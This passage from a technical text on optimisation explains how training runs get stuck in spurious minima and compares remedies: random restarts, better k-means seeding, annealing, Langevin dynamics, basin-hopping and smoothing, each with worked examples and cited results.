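| Biases random from −10 to 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.0013 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so two of these starts left the network no better than guessing, even though the same network reached a loss near zero from the standard start. For the milder biases in the last row, Goldblum and colleagues got a poor result only with momentum switched off.

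The curvature figures need some caution. They come from multiplying a random vector 500 times by a shifted Hessian. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 113,600 at the copied classifier, compared with 24 after a standard start. If the shift equals 113,600, a direction with curvature −1 would grow by only 0.4% relative to a flat one over the 500 multiplications, so the check could miss a direction in which the loss decreases. The theorem supports calling the copied classifier a local minimum, but for the other starts it is safer to say only that training stalled.

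Either way, the experiment shows that spurious minima exist in networks of this kind and that training from standard initial weights avoids them. Practitioners found those weights through years of trial and error, so the success of ordinary training depends on the combination of loss, initial weights and optimiser, not on the loss alone.

### Telling apart the causes of a stall

A training loss can stop falling because the run has reached a spurious minimum, because it is on a long plateau near a saddle, or because its step is too large for the valley it is in. On the two-valley function, for example, a run started at x = −1 with η = 0.2 is in the valley of the global minimum, but it ends up jumping back and forth between −0.919 and −1.234. The objective alternates between −1.895 and −1.961 and never reaches its minimum of −2.056. Reducing the step to 0.05 brings the run to the bottom.

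| Cause | Full gradient | Lowest curvature | What lets the loss fall again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious minimum | Zero | Not negative | Leaving the valley; neither more steps nor smaller ones help |
| Plateau near a strict saddle | Small, eventually growing | Negative | More steps, or a small random push |
| Step too large | Large, often reversing direction | Positive in the simplest case | A smaller step |

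In practice, the gradient of a single mini-batch is not zero even at a minimum, so testing for a critical point requires the gradient over all the data. The loss of a large network also has curvature close to zero in many directions, which makes it hard to distinguish degenerate saddles, flat minima and the slow channels found by Martinelli and colleagues.

Even with complete records, it is unclear why the loss rose sharply in the two unusual runs of van der Wal and colleagues. A spurious minimum cannot explain the rise, because small downhill steps never leave one. Instability is more likely, but the other eight runs of the same size used the same step-size schedule without trouble, and the paper does not trace the spikes to the step size. The weights of the two runs began to deviate long before their accuracy suffered, but predicting final performance from weight statistics required at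 least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

Training can also be slow without being stuck at a local minimum or saddle point. Goodfellow and colleagues found no sign that either held up SGD in their networks, and suggested that the main difficulties were noisy gradients and large differences in curvature between directions.

### Whether the lowest training loss is worth finding

The purpose of training is a low population loss, but a network large enough to memorise its data can have a population loss much higher than its training loss. An optimiser that always found the global minimum of the training loss would therefore not necessarily produce a better network.

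An 18-layer network can reach 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when every training image has a random label, although these labels contain nothing that would help it classify a new image. Liu and colleagues showed in 2020, and Vlaar and Frankle later confirmed, that a network that first memorises random labels and then trains on the correct ones ends with lower test accuracy than one trained on the correct labels from scratch. This gap appears only without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

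Yu and Morozov's quasi-Newton runs also suggest that lower minima of the training loss can be worse solutions. Their test loss was comparable to that of SGD if they stopped training when test loss was lowest. If they continued, training loss kept falling, but test loss rose steeply on three of the four networks.

Solutions that fit the training data equally well can also perform differently on new data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear network in which seven input sources and seven output destinations shared one hidden layer. The task was the same for every pairing, but training included only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, both fitted the training pairings, but only SGD also got the other 35 right. SGD had learned a shared hidden layer of approximately rank 4, the lowest rank the task allows,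 while spectral descent had memorised the pairings one by one. SGD does not always do better. When each MNIST digit included a pixel whose position revealed the label, SGD relied on that pixel less than Muon did if it was faint, and more if it was bright.

Memorisation matters less when a model sees each piece of text only once. The loss on a new batch, measured before the model trains on it, then estimates the population loss, which is what training aims to lower. Global minima of the empirical loss are a poor target mainly when a network passes over a limited data set many times.

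### Guess and check

The *volume hypothesis* is the idea that most solutions that fit the training data also generalise well. If this is true, the choice of optimiser should hardly matter. A method called *guess and check* tests the hypothesis directly by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data. The method uses no gradients, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum. It is practical only for tiny problems, and the experimental results conflict. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attributed this to confounding factors in the experiments and found that it generalised worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

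Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) answered the title question of *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* for some cases of matrix sensing. The learner represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices of width k, optionally with an activation function between them. The test measures errors on weighted sums of the matrix's entries that the training data do not determine.

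Guess and check fails at large width k if the activation function satisfies σ(−t) = −σ(t), as tanh does, or if there is no activation function. As k grows, the entries of the product become independent Gaussian numbers, so in the limit the measured sums carry no information about the unmeasured ones. A draw that fits the data is then no more likely to be right elsewhere than a draw made without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference in probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Gradient descent from small initial weights, by contrast, provably recovers the matrix when d = 2, there is no activation function and the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property.

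A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the others. If the target also has rank one, a deep product that fits the measurements is therefore probably close to the target, and the probability that it isn't falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the depth. The proof of this result assumes no activation function, a target of norm one, measurements with the restricted isometry property, and random weights rescaled so that the product has norm one.

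Alexander and colleagues checked both results on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, which leave 10 of the 25 dimensions undetermined. With two layers, guess and check got worse with width until it matched random drawing, while gradient descent did well at every width. With width 5, guess and check improved with depth. They could not run the test for ordinary ReLU because too few random draws fitted the data. The width theorem uses a fixed threshold for how closely a draw must fit the data, so it does not rule out that a much stricter fit would generalise well at any given width.

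## Random restarts

The simplest remedy for a run that ends in a spurious minimum is to *restart* from another random point and keep the best result. This requires only a way to draw starting points and compare final values, and the runs can be done in parallel. The number of runs needed depends on p, the probability that a single run reaches the global minimum.

### How many runs

If the starting points are independent, N runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this probability below δ requires

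N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the formula gives about 4.6/p runs when p is small. The first success takes 1/p runs on average.

| Problem | p | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-valley function, starts in [−2, 2] | 0.5675 | 6 |
| Two-valley function, starts in [0, 2] | 0.135 | 32 |
| 17 student neurons, 17 teacher neurons | 0.1309 | 33 |
| 18 student neurons, 17 teacher neurons | 0.5929 | 6 |

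The last two rows use the success rates that Huang and colleagues measured. In those rows, one extra neuron saves 27 runs and makes each run only slightly slower.

If each restart has a positive probability p of success, enough restarts will bring the probability of at least one success as close to one as the user likes. *BLOC* (Das, Banerjee and Bhuyan, 2026) lists global reachability under randomised restarts among the guarantees for its method of estimating correlation matrices. Reachability in the limit does not bound the number of restarts N, however, and p can be extremely small.

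Restarts also depend on the descent within each run, because descent means a start only has to land in the right basin. Without it, the best of N independent samples approaches the minimum very slowly in high dimensions. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2026) gives a rate of N^(−2/d) for d parameters, so halving the remaining gap with 100 parameters takes 2⁵⁰ times as many samples. The paper's noisy searches finish with gradient descent for this reason.

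### Problems with many parts

If a problem consists of m independent parts and a run solves each part with probability q, the run solves all of them with probability p = qᵐ. With q = 0.9 and m = 100, p is about 2.7 in 100,000, and it takes about 173,000 runs to have a 99% chance that at least one solves every part.

Almost all of this work is wasted, because a typical run solves 90 of the 100 parts and the next run starts all of them again. Someone who knew how the problem divides into parts could restart each one separately. Four runs per part, or 400 small runs instead of 17 million, would then solve all 100 parts with a probability of about 99%, because the chance that all four runs fail on a given part is 0.0001.

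Keeping the best of many runs helps little even when the goal is just a lower value, not the global minimum. In the earlier sum of 10,000 two-valley functions, the best of 1,000 runs is typically only 0.03 per coordinate below the average run, while the global minimum is 0.86 per coordinate below that average.

### Gaussian mixtures

The same multiplication occurs in the standard statistical problem of fitting a *Gaussian mixture model*, which treats data as draws from M bell-shaped clusters. Fitting the model means finding the cluster centres that make the data most probable, or equivalently minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability. The usual algorithm, *expectation-maximisation* (EM), alternates between computing how much each data point belongs to each cluster and moving each centre to the average of the data, weighted by those memberships. The textbook *Statistical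 Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the common advice to run EM from several starts and keep the best fit.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, showed that random restarts can fail badly even when the clusters are well separated, with equal weights and known unit variances, and data are unlimited. Their smallest example has true centres at −R, R and γR on a line, with γ large. If one fitted centre sits near 0, covering the first two clusters, and the other two both sit near γR, the fit is close to a spurious minimum. The points near γR keep both of those centres from moving back. Increasing R can make the spurious minimum worse than the global one by any chosen amount.

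For larger M they nested this construction. The true centres form two groups that are far apart, each group consists of two smaller groups, and so on down to single centres. A random start draws M starting centres from the data. If some land in each of the two main groups, the number in each group never changes, so each must receive exactly half. The same must then hold within each half. If s(M) is the probability of a good start, this gives approximately

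s(M) ≤ 2^(1−M) + ½ s(M/2)².

The square appears because both halves must succeed. The first term covers starts that put every centre in one group, because the proof does not rule them out. Applying the bound repeatedly gives these figures.

| Clusters M | Success probability, at most | Runs for 99% confidence, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 21 |
| 16 | 0.021 | 221 |
| 32 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 22,000 |
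| 64 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 200 million |

In general, a random start fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM) for some constant c > 0. The theorem also covers gradient EM, which is ordinary gradient descent on this objective. Jin and colleagues proved that gradient EM converges to a stationary point, and that this point is a strict saddle with probability zero, so the failures are most likely due to spurious minima. The failure bound concerns mixtures built to be difficult, and many real mixtures are easier.

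Comparing the average of the fitted centres with the average of the data can expose some of these failures without further runs. With equal weights, the two averages are equal at a correct fit. In the three-cluster example, the true average is γR/3, but the average of the centres at the spurious minimum is about 2γR/3. *On the Behavior of the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models* (2018) reports that many of the spurious solutions in its experiments failed this test.

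### Better starts or more starts

*K-means* is a simpler relative of EM that assigns each point wholly to its nearest centre and minimises the sum of squared distances. Sieranoja and Fränti compared random starting centres with a method called *maxmin* on benchmark data sets with known clusters (Sieranoja, 2020, *Clustering with kNN graph and k-means*). Maxmin picks one data point at random, then repeatedly adds the point furthest from the centres chosen so far.

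| Starting centres | Clusters wrong, one run | Clusters wrong, best of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random data points | 15% | 6% |
| Maxmin | 6% | 1% |

One run with maxmin was therefore about as accurate as the best of 100 random starts. Maxmin's advantage over random starts is greatest when clusters vary in size. In one data set, five of the eight clusters hold only 500 of the 6,500 points. A random start puts five centres among those points about once in 8,430 runs, whereas maxmin solved the problem in 22% of runs and *k-means++* in 51%. *K-means++* draws each new centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing one. According to *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025), the library scikit-learn uses a greedy variant that tries several candidates for each new centre.

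As with mixtures, success became rarer as the number of clusters grew. On a data set with 50 clusters, maxmin needed 216 runs on average to get every cluster right. K-means++ needed 138 runs to get all but one right and 8,696 to get the last one. Random centres never succeeded in 200,000 runs. Overlap between clusters made k-means more reliable, because centres can move from one cluster to another only if there are points in between.

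### A thousand starts on a small network

Random restarts work well when each run takes little computation and many runs succeed. In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) estimated what it costs a Chinese retailer's stores to hold laundry detergent in stock. They modelled the cost with two small neural networks, with 77 parameters in total, fitted to about a million daily observations. Of 1,000 random starts, 383 reached an objective within 0.5% of the lowest value found. At that rate, 10 runs give a 99% chance of at least one such result.

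Moving the slow computation out of the objective made 1,000 runs practical. That computation took 208 minutes but was done once for all runs, and each run then took 1.4 minutes. A thousand runs therefore took only 7.7 times as long as one.

Oğuz and Bray's results were less encouraging on simulated data, where the true cost function is known. Depending on the estimation method, 80% to 86% of runs failed, meaning that their error was at least 50% larger than that of the best run in the same set-up. Oğuz and Bray used the restart formula with a failure rate of 80% to recommend at least 21 starts. For their own method, which failed in 85% of runs, the formula gives 29. Even that may be too few, because users have to choose the run with the lowest objective, which may not have the smallest error in the cost function.

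### When runs agree

Oğuz and Bray interpret their 383 similar results, all within 0.5% of the best value found, as evidence of a broad valley of nearly equivalent solutions. This is plausible, but the global minimum could be lower than the best value they found.

If N random starts find nothing better, the restart formula implies with 95% confidence that each start has less than about a 3/N chance of reaching a better basin. For 1,000 starts, that is 0.3%. This does not limit how deep a rarer basin could be. In the data set with unequal clusters, 1,000 random starts would all miss the correct solution about 89% of the time.

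Runs can also agree because they start too close together. Sieranoja tested a method that assigns every point to a random cluster and uses the cluster averages as starting centres. These averages all lie near the middle of the data, so different runs often end at identical solutions. Despite this agreement, the method made the most errors of all those tested, and repeating it hardly helped.

Researchers usually choose the number of restarts arbitrarily. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that 10, 20, 50 and 100 are all common, and that the choice can decide whether a new method appears to beat k-means++. The paper proposes a stopping rule based on the *Good–Turing estimate*, which estimates the probability of seeing something new as the share of observations seen exactly once. If five of the minima found in 100 runs came up only once, the next run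 has about a 5% chance of finding a new minimum. The estimate does not indicate whether that minimum would be lower than the best one found so far.

### Stopping weak runs early

Running every start to the end wastes computation if poor runs are recognisable early. *Successive halving* starts many runs, stops the worse half after a short time, gives the survivors twice as many steps as in the previous round, and repeats. With 64 runs and a first round of 100 steps, the last survivor gets 12,700 steps in total and the whole search takes 44,800. Running all 64 to that length would take 812,800.

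The saving depends on early values predicting final ones, and they may not. On the two-valley function with a step size of 0.05, a run from x = 0.2 has a higher value than a run from x = 0.8 until the tenth step, yet it ends 1.98 lower. A rule that compared them after five steps would keep the wrong one. Long plateaus make this worse, because a run about to leave a saddle may look stuck. A longer first round makes such mistakes less likely but saves less computation.

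### Choosing the best run on a small validation set

In machine learning, people often choose among runs by accuracy on a *validation set*, which is data kept out of training. On average, the chosen run's validation accuracy overestimates its accuracy on new data, because picking the highest score favours runs that scored well partly by chance.

Suppose 100 runs all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the validation set has 1,000 examples. Each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 92.4% on average, 2.4 points above its true accuracy. With 10,000 examples, the best score would be about 90.8%. Runs on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve it.

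When the runs differ in true accuracy, part of the best run's lead is real. If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 100 runs leads the average by about 2.5 points on the 1,000 examples, but only about 0.2 points of that is a real improvement. An unbiased score requires test data that was not used to choose the run. A fair comparison between two methods also requires giving both the same number of restarts or the same computing time.

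### Wide networks as many restarts in one

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed something close to running many random restarts within one wide network. They trained a network, removed the weights with the smallest final magnitudes, reset the rest to their original starting values and trained again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, subnetworks with 10–20% of the weights or fewer matched the test accuracy of the full network. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. They called these subnetworks "winning tickets" and conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, and so more chances that one has a lucky start.

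If this is right, increasing a network's width could be much more efficient than ordinary restarts on problems with many parts. Different neurons could solve different parts, so a lucky start for one part would not have to coincide with lucky starts for all the others.

Later work weakened the evidence for the conjecture:

- Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that the original starting values gave no advantage over new random ones when they trained with a well-chosen, larger learning rate.
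- Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that in larger networks, resetting to the starting values did not work. Resetting to values from slightly later in training did, so the random start alone did not determine the winners.
- Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that winning tickets return to the solution from which the pruning derived them. Their success is therefore not an independent lucky draw, because the choice of weights already contains information about where training ended.

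*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a sufficiently wide random network contains, without any training, a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network with bounded weights. It did not show that gradient descent succeeds by finding such a subnetwork.

In the teacher-student experiments, going from 17 to 18 student neurons raises the success rate as much as about six restarts would. Safran and colleagues' splitting theorem explains much of this gain without relying on a lucky subnetwork. Wide networks may therefore need fewer restarts mainly because their objective has a different shape, although the experiments do not rule out that having more random starting weights also helps.

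## Noise, annealing and smoothing

A restart discards all the information from a failed run. A search can instead continue from its current point and sometimes move uphill, which lets it cross the ridge around a spurious minimum and escape.

The *Metropolis algorithm* of 1953 controls these uphill moves with a number T, the *temperature*. It proposes a small random move and computes the change Δ in the objective. If Δ is zero or negative, the search makes the move. If Δ is positive, it makes the move with probability

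exp(−Δ/T)

and otherwise stays where it is. At T = 0.05, it accepts a rise of 0.1 about 13.5% of the time and a rise of 0.5 about once in 22,000 attempts.

*Langevin dynamics* adds Gaussian noise to each gradient descent step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ) + √(2ηT) ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. At a fixed temperature, both methods settle into the same long-run behaviour (in the Langevin case, for small steps and objectives that grow fast enough far away). The density at x is then proportional to exp(−f(x)/T), the *Gibbs distribution*. As T falls, this distribution concentrates on the global minima, but a search takes longer and longer to reach it.

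### The time to cross a barrier

To leave a valley, a search has to climb to the lowest point on the surrounding ridge. If that point is a height B above the minimum, the average escape time at temperature T is of order exp(B/T). In one dimension, the low-temperature *Eyring–Kramers formula* gives the factor in front as 2π/√(ab), where a is the curvature at the minimum and b is the size of the curvature at the top of the ridge.

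For the two-valley function x⁴ − 2x² + x, B is 0.203 from the spurious minimum and 2.186 from the global one.

| Temperature | exp(B/T), leaving the spurious minimum | exp(B/T), leaving the global minimum | Long-run share of time in the right valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 79 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 56,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.05 | 58 | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵% |

At T = 0.05 and a step size of 0.05, the formula gives about 2,000 steps to leave the spurious minimum and 2 × 10²⁰ to leave the global one. Slow cooling works here because of this difference. A hot search crosses the ridge in both directions. As the temperature falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the search can still leave the spurious minimum on the right but almost never leaves the global one on the left. If the temperature drops to zero within a few dozen steps, a run caught on the right stays there.

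### Simulated annealing

*Simulated annealing* is the Metropolis algorithm with a falling temperature. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed it in 1983, and Černý independently in 1985. The name comes from the slow cooling of a solid until it settles into a low-energy state.

*Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Hajek, 1988) gives the exact condition for simulated annealing to succeed on a finite set of points, such as a fine grid. Let d* be the smallest height such that, from every point, some path leads to a global minimum without climbing more than d* above its starting value. The probability of being at a global minimum tends to one exactly when the temperature T(t) tends to zero and the sum of exp(−d*/T(t)) over all steps t is infinite.

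Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) explain in *Simulated Annealing* that each term in the sum is roughly the chance of escaping from the deepest spurious valley at step t. If the sum is infinite, the search keeps escaping however late it falls in, but if the sum is finite, it can get stuck there permanently.

For the schedule T(t) = c/log t, the condition becomes c ≥ d*. This schedule reaches temperature T after exp(c/T) steps, so halving the temperature squares the number of steps. For the two-valley function, d* is 0.203, so the schedule needs at least 58 steps to reach a temperature of 0.05 and about 650 million to reach 0.01. If d* were 2, reaching 0.05 would take at least 2 × 10¹⁷ steps.

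The guarantee is also a weak reason to prefer annealing. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that a purely random walk eventually visits a global minimum too, and that the bound on its chance of not having done so shrinks faster than annealing's over very long times. The constants in these bounds are often larger than the number of points, so the analysis cannot establish that annealing is better than checking every point.

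Practitioners usually cool much faster, multiplying the temperature by a fixed factor at each stage. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report mixed results from large tests by Johnson and colleagues. On the travelling salesman problem, annealing did better than repeated simple local search but consistently did worse than the specialised Lin–Kernighan method. On graph partitioning, it was at best about 5% better than the leading alternatives given the same computing time.

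### Problems with many parts

Noise works better than restarts when a problem has many independent parts. In the earlier sum of 10,000 two-valley functions, a restart succeeds only if every coordinate starts in its lower valley. A Langevin run can correct the coordinates separately, because a coordinate that reaches its lower valley almost always stays there while noise moves the others out of their higher valleys.

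At T = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a coordinate takes about 300 steps on average to leave the right-hand valley, and in the long run it has about a 4 in a billion chance of being there. After roughly 4,000 noisy steps followed by plain descent, there is about a 99% chance that all 10,000 coordinates are at their global minima. For a single run of plain descent from a random start, the chance is about 10⁻²⁴⁶⁰.

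In 1985, Hajek analysed a similar case, a problem made up of N identical three-state parts that do not interact. At a suitable fixed temperature, the expected time to find the global minimum grows only polynomially with N, although there are 3ᴺ states. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis hoped that this would still hold if the parts interacted weakly, but they knew of no proof.

### Guarantees for Langevin methods

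*Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* is Langevin dynamics with mini-batch gradients. In *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) bounded the gap between its final expected population loss and the lowest possible value. They assumed that each example's loss is smooth and that, far from the origin, its gradient points outwards with a strength proportional to the distance. Weight decay ensures the second condition if the rest of the loss has bounded slope.

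With d parameters, n training examples and a fixed temperature T, their bound has three parts:

- an error from using finite steps and noisy gradients, which shrinks with smaller steps, longer runs and larger batches;
- a gap between training and population loss of order (1/T + d)²/(λn);
- an excess of order dT·log(1/T + 1), because a sample from the Gibbs distribution lies above the minimum.

The temperature T needed to get close to a minimum depends on the number of parameters. Near an ordinary minimum, each parameter adds about T/2 to the average loss, so a model with a million parameters needs T below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for its average loss to be within 0.01 of the minimum.

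The *spectral gap* λ sets how fast the run approaches the Gibbs distribution. Raginsky and colleagues' general estimate of 1/λ grows exponentially in both 1/T and d. The exponential growth in 1/T is unavoidable when there are several minima, because the run has to cross the barriers between them. The exponential growth in d comes from a deliberately conservative estimate, and problems with more structure may avoid it. If every step uses fresh data, the number of steps scales like exp(d + 1/ε) for a target accuracy ε, and exp(d) alone is about 10⁴³⁴ for 1,000 parameters.

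### Separating search from refinement

Annealing uses the temperature both to find the right valley and to settle accurately at its bottom. In September 2026, Kontoyiannis and Meyn analysed a method that separates these tasks. It runs N Langevin searches at a fixed temperature, keeps the best point any of them visited, and starts one plain descent from there.

Suppose the result must be within ε of the global minimum with probability 1 − δ, and let L = ln(1/δ). At low temperature, a settled Langevin run is more than ε above the minimum with probability about exp(−ε/T). Without a final descent, a single run therefore needs T = ε/L, and crossing a barrier B takes time of about exp(BL/ε). Annealing takes time of the same order.

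If a final descent follows the search, the search only has to come within h of the lowest value, provided that descent from every such point leads to the global minimum. Each of the N searches can be allowed to fail with probability δ^(1/N), so T can rise to Nh/L. The total time is then about N·exp(BL/(hN)), plus the final descent, whose length grows only as log(1/ε). For the two-valley function, h is 1.98 and B is 0.203. With ε = δ = 0.01, the exponential is about 10⁴⁰ without the final descent and below 2 with it, even for a single search. These formulas keep only the exponential and leave out constant factors, which can be large.

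Their tests on the Rastrigin function, which sums 10 + x² − 10cos(2πx) over the coordinates, varied the number of parameters. The table gives the approximate computing time needed to get within 10⁻⁵ of the global minimum with 95% probability.

| Parameters | Local minima | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,969 | under a second |
| 5 | 10⁹ | a minute |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 9 hours |

The increase comes from the small difference in depth between valleys, not from the barrier, which is about 19.3 for any number of parameters. The central valley is only about 1 lower than its neighbours, so a search hot enough to cross such barriers spends much of its time in the wrong valleys. At T = 2.2, the best temperature found for ten parameters, each coordinate is in the central valley about 38% of the time, and all ten are there together only about 1/16,000 of the time. The sum of two-valley functions is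 easy because its valleys differ in depth by ten times the barrier.

The low-temperature formulas gave a temperature of 23 for the ten-parameter problem, about ten times too high. They show what makes a problem hard but are unreliable for choosing settings.

Without a final descent, the best of many samples at a fixed temperature improves at the very slow rate given in the section on restarts. Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that lowering the temperature along with ε makes the number of samples needed grow only as 1/ε, but with a constant factor of 120 for 10 parameters and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 100. This count excludes the time needed to produce each sample, which generally rises as the temperature falls.

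In *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on R^d*, Galatolo and Chrétien (September 2026) model SGD as gradient descent with a fixed step size plus independent random noise. They prove that the time until a run first enters a small ball around a given point has an approximately exponential distribution with mean 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of time spent in the ball. The result holds in the limit of small balls, for a run that has already settled into its long-run distribution, and requires the gradient to point outwards far from the origin.

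The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so halving the radius of a small ball multiplies the mean time to reach it by about 2ᵈ. This factor is about 1,000 for 10 parameters and 10³⁰ for 100. Descent with noise of a fixed strength is therefore a very slow way to locate a minimum precisely in high dimensions. A final descent without noise avoids this problem because it only has to start somewhere in the right basin, which can be much larger than the ball.

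### Mini-batch noise as a temperature

SGD has noise of its own. If each coordinate of the mini-batch gradient has variance σ², one step adds noise with variance η²σ². A Langevin step adds 2ηT, so the two match when

T = ησ²/2.

Doubling the step size doubles this effective temperature, and so does halving the batch size, because σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size. Shrinking the step size during training therefore acts like cooling. On the two-valley function with σ = 1, a step size of 0.1 corresponds to T = 0.05. Halving the step size raises exp(B/T) at the spurious minimum from 58 to about 3,300.

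Work by Azizian and colleagues, which Galatolo and Chrétien summarise, supports part of this analogy. With a constant step size, SGD concentrates in the long run around certain sets of stationary points, and it is exponentially more likely to be near some of these sets than others. When the steps are small, the time to reach a global minimum depends on the hardest barriers between the start and that minimum. But the energy levels that determine where SGD spends its time depend on the noise as well as the objective, so SGD need not concentrate around the global minimum.

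The two-valley function shows how this can happen when the gradient noise is stronger in the left valley than in the right. The run leaves the left valley at a rate of about exp(−2.186/T_left) and the right one at about exp(−0.203/T_right). If T_left is more than 10.8 times T_right, the run spends most of its time in the spurious valley. This only requires the standard deviation of the noise to be 3.3 times as large on the left.

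Mini-batch noise can also be too weak in some directions to replace added noise, as the section on saddle points explained. In their theorem, Raginsky and colleagues rely on added Gaussian noise for exploration and treat mini-batch noise as an error. To keep that error small, they suggest batches of at least (ln(1/ε)/ε)⁴ examples, which is about 280,000 when their accuracy parameter ε is 0.1.

Large steps resemble high temperature even less. With thermal noise, a search crosses a ridge at a rate that depends on the ridge's height, whereas a long step can jump over a high ridge if it is narrow enough. Large steps also destabilise sharply curved minima. As an earlier section showed, a step size between 0.187 and 0.452 makes the global minimum of the two-valley function repel nearby runs, while the spurious minimum still attracts them. Large steps favour gently curved valleys, even over the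 deeper ones where a low-temperature search tends to settle.

### Basin-hopping

*Basin-hopping* takes ridges out of the search. It replaces the objective at each point with the value of the local minimum that descent reaches from there, which turns the landscape into a set of flat steps and leaves every minimum at its original height. Each hop has three stages:

1. Move the current point by a random amount.
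2. Run descent to the nearest local minimum.
3. Accept or reject the new minimum with the Metropolis rule, using the difference between the two minima as Δ.

On the two-valley function, the transformed objective is −2.056 to the left of 0.270 and −0.073 to the right. From the spurious minimum, a random move drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] has about a 22% chance of landing on the left, and the rule always accepts such a move. The search reaches the global minimum in under five hops on average, and no move from there is long enough to take it back.

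In *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, Wales and Doye (1997) tested basin-hopping on Lennard-Jones clusters of up to 110 atoms. Each pair of atoms at distance r contributes 4(r⁻¹² − r⁻⁶) to the energy, so atoms repel each other when they are close and attract each other when they are further apart. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. A cluster of N atoms has 3N coordinates, and there are an estimated 10²¹ local minima for 55 atoms.

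At most sizes, the lowest-energy arrangement known is built around an icosahedron and is fairly easy to find. The 38-atom cluster is the classic hard case because its lowest-energy arrangement known is a truncated octahedron, a piece of an ordinary crystal lattice. A high energy barrier separates this arrangement from the icosahedral ones, which are more numerous and more like the disordered liquid.

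As a result, the truncated octahedron becomes the most probable arrangement only below a temperature of about 0.12. Clusters typically melt at 0.2 to 0.3, and at 0.12 they rearrange very slowly. An annealing run therefore tends to settle into an icosahedral arrangement as the temperature falls and stay there.

Wales and Doye ran basin-hopping at a temperature of 0.8, starting from random arrangements and making 5,000 hops per run.

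| Atoms | Runs that found the lowest known arrangement |
|---|---|
| 38 | 4 of 5 |
| 75 | 4 of 100 |
| 102 | 3 of 100 |

At 38 atoms, the method first succeeded within 1,000 hops on average. At 75 atoms, the lowest-energy arrangement known belongs to a third family, the decahedral one, and every failed run ended in the best icosahedral arrangement. The restart formula gives 113 runs for a 99% chance of success at this size. With added shorter runs started from neighbouring sizes, the method found the lowest arrangement then known at every size up to 110 atoms, and improved on earlier records at three sizes. These results do not prove that no lower arrangement exists.

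At 98 atoms, a lower-energy arrangement did exist. Doye's *Physical perspectives on the global optimization of atomic clusters* gives the lowest one as a Leary tetrahedron, which researchers found after the 1997 search. Doye also explains why a few sizes are exceptions. Icosahedral arrangements usually have the most neighbouring pairs of atoms, but they strain the distances between them, and they are least stable when their outer layer is about half full. Another shape can then have lower energy if it is complete at that size, as the truncated octahedron is at 38 atoms.

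Basin-hopping works partly because it removes the ridges and partly because low minima have large basins. *Thermodynamics and the Global Optimization of Lennard-Jones clusters* reports that these basins are much larger than those of high minima. At high temperatures, ordinary Langevin or Metropolis searches favour the high minima because there are so many of them, but in basin-hopping the large basins of the low minima partly offset this. The search therefore still has a useful probability of being in the truncated octahedron at temperatures where it can move between families of arrangements. For 55 atoms, where all the low arrangements belong to one family, the search needed fewer than 200 descents on average over a wide range of temperatures.

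Each hop includes a full local descent, so it takes far more computation than a Langevin step. The method also depends on deep minima having large basins, which is not true of every objective.

### Smoothing the objective

*Graduated optimisation* starts with a blurred version of the objective, minimises that, and then removes the blur in stages, starting each stage from the previous result. The usual blur replaces f(x) with its average over Gaussian noise of width s around x. For the two-valley function, this average is

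x⁴ − (2 − 6s²)x² + x,

plus a constant. Smoothing therefore has the same effect as adding the penalty λx² with λ = 6s². As with that penalty, the spurious minimum merges with the ridge at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.29. Beyond s ≈ 0.58, the function is convex. Descent on the blurred function finds the left valley from any start, and it stays there as s shrinks to zero and the minimum moves to −1.107.

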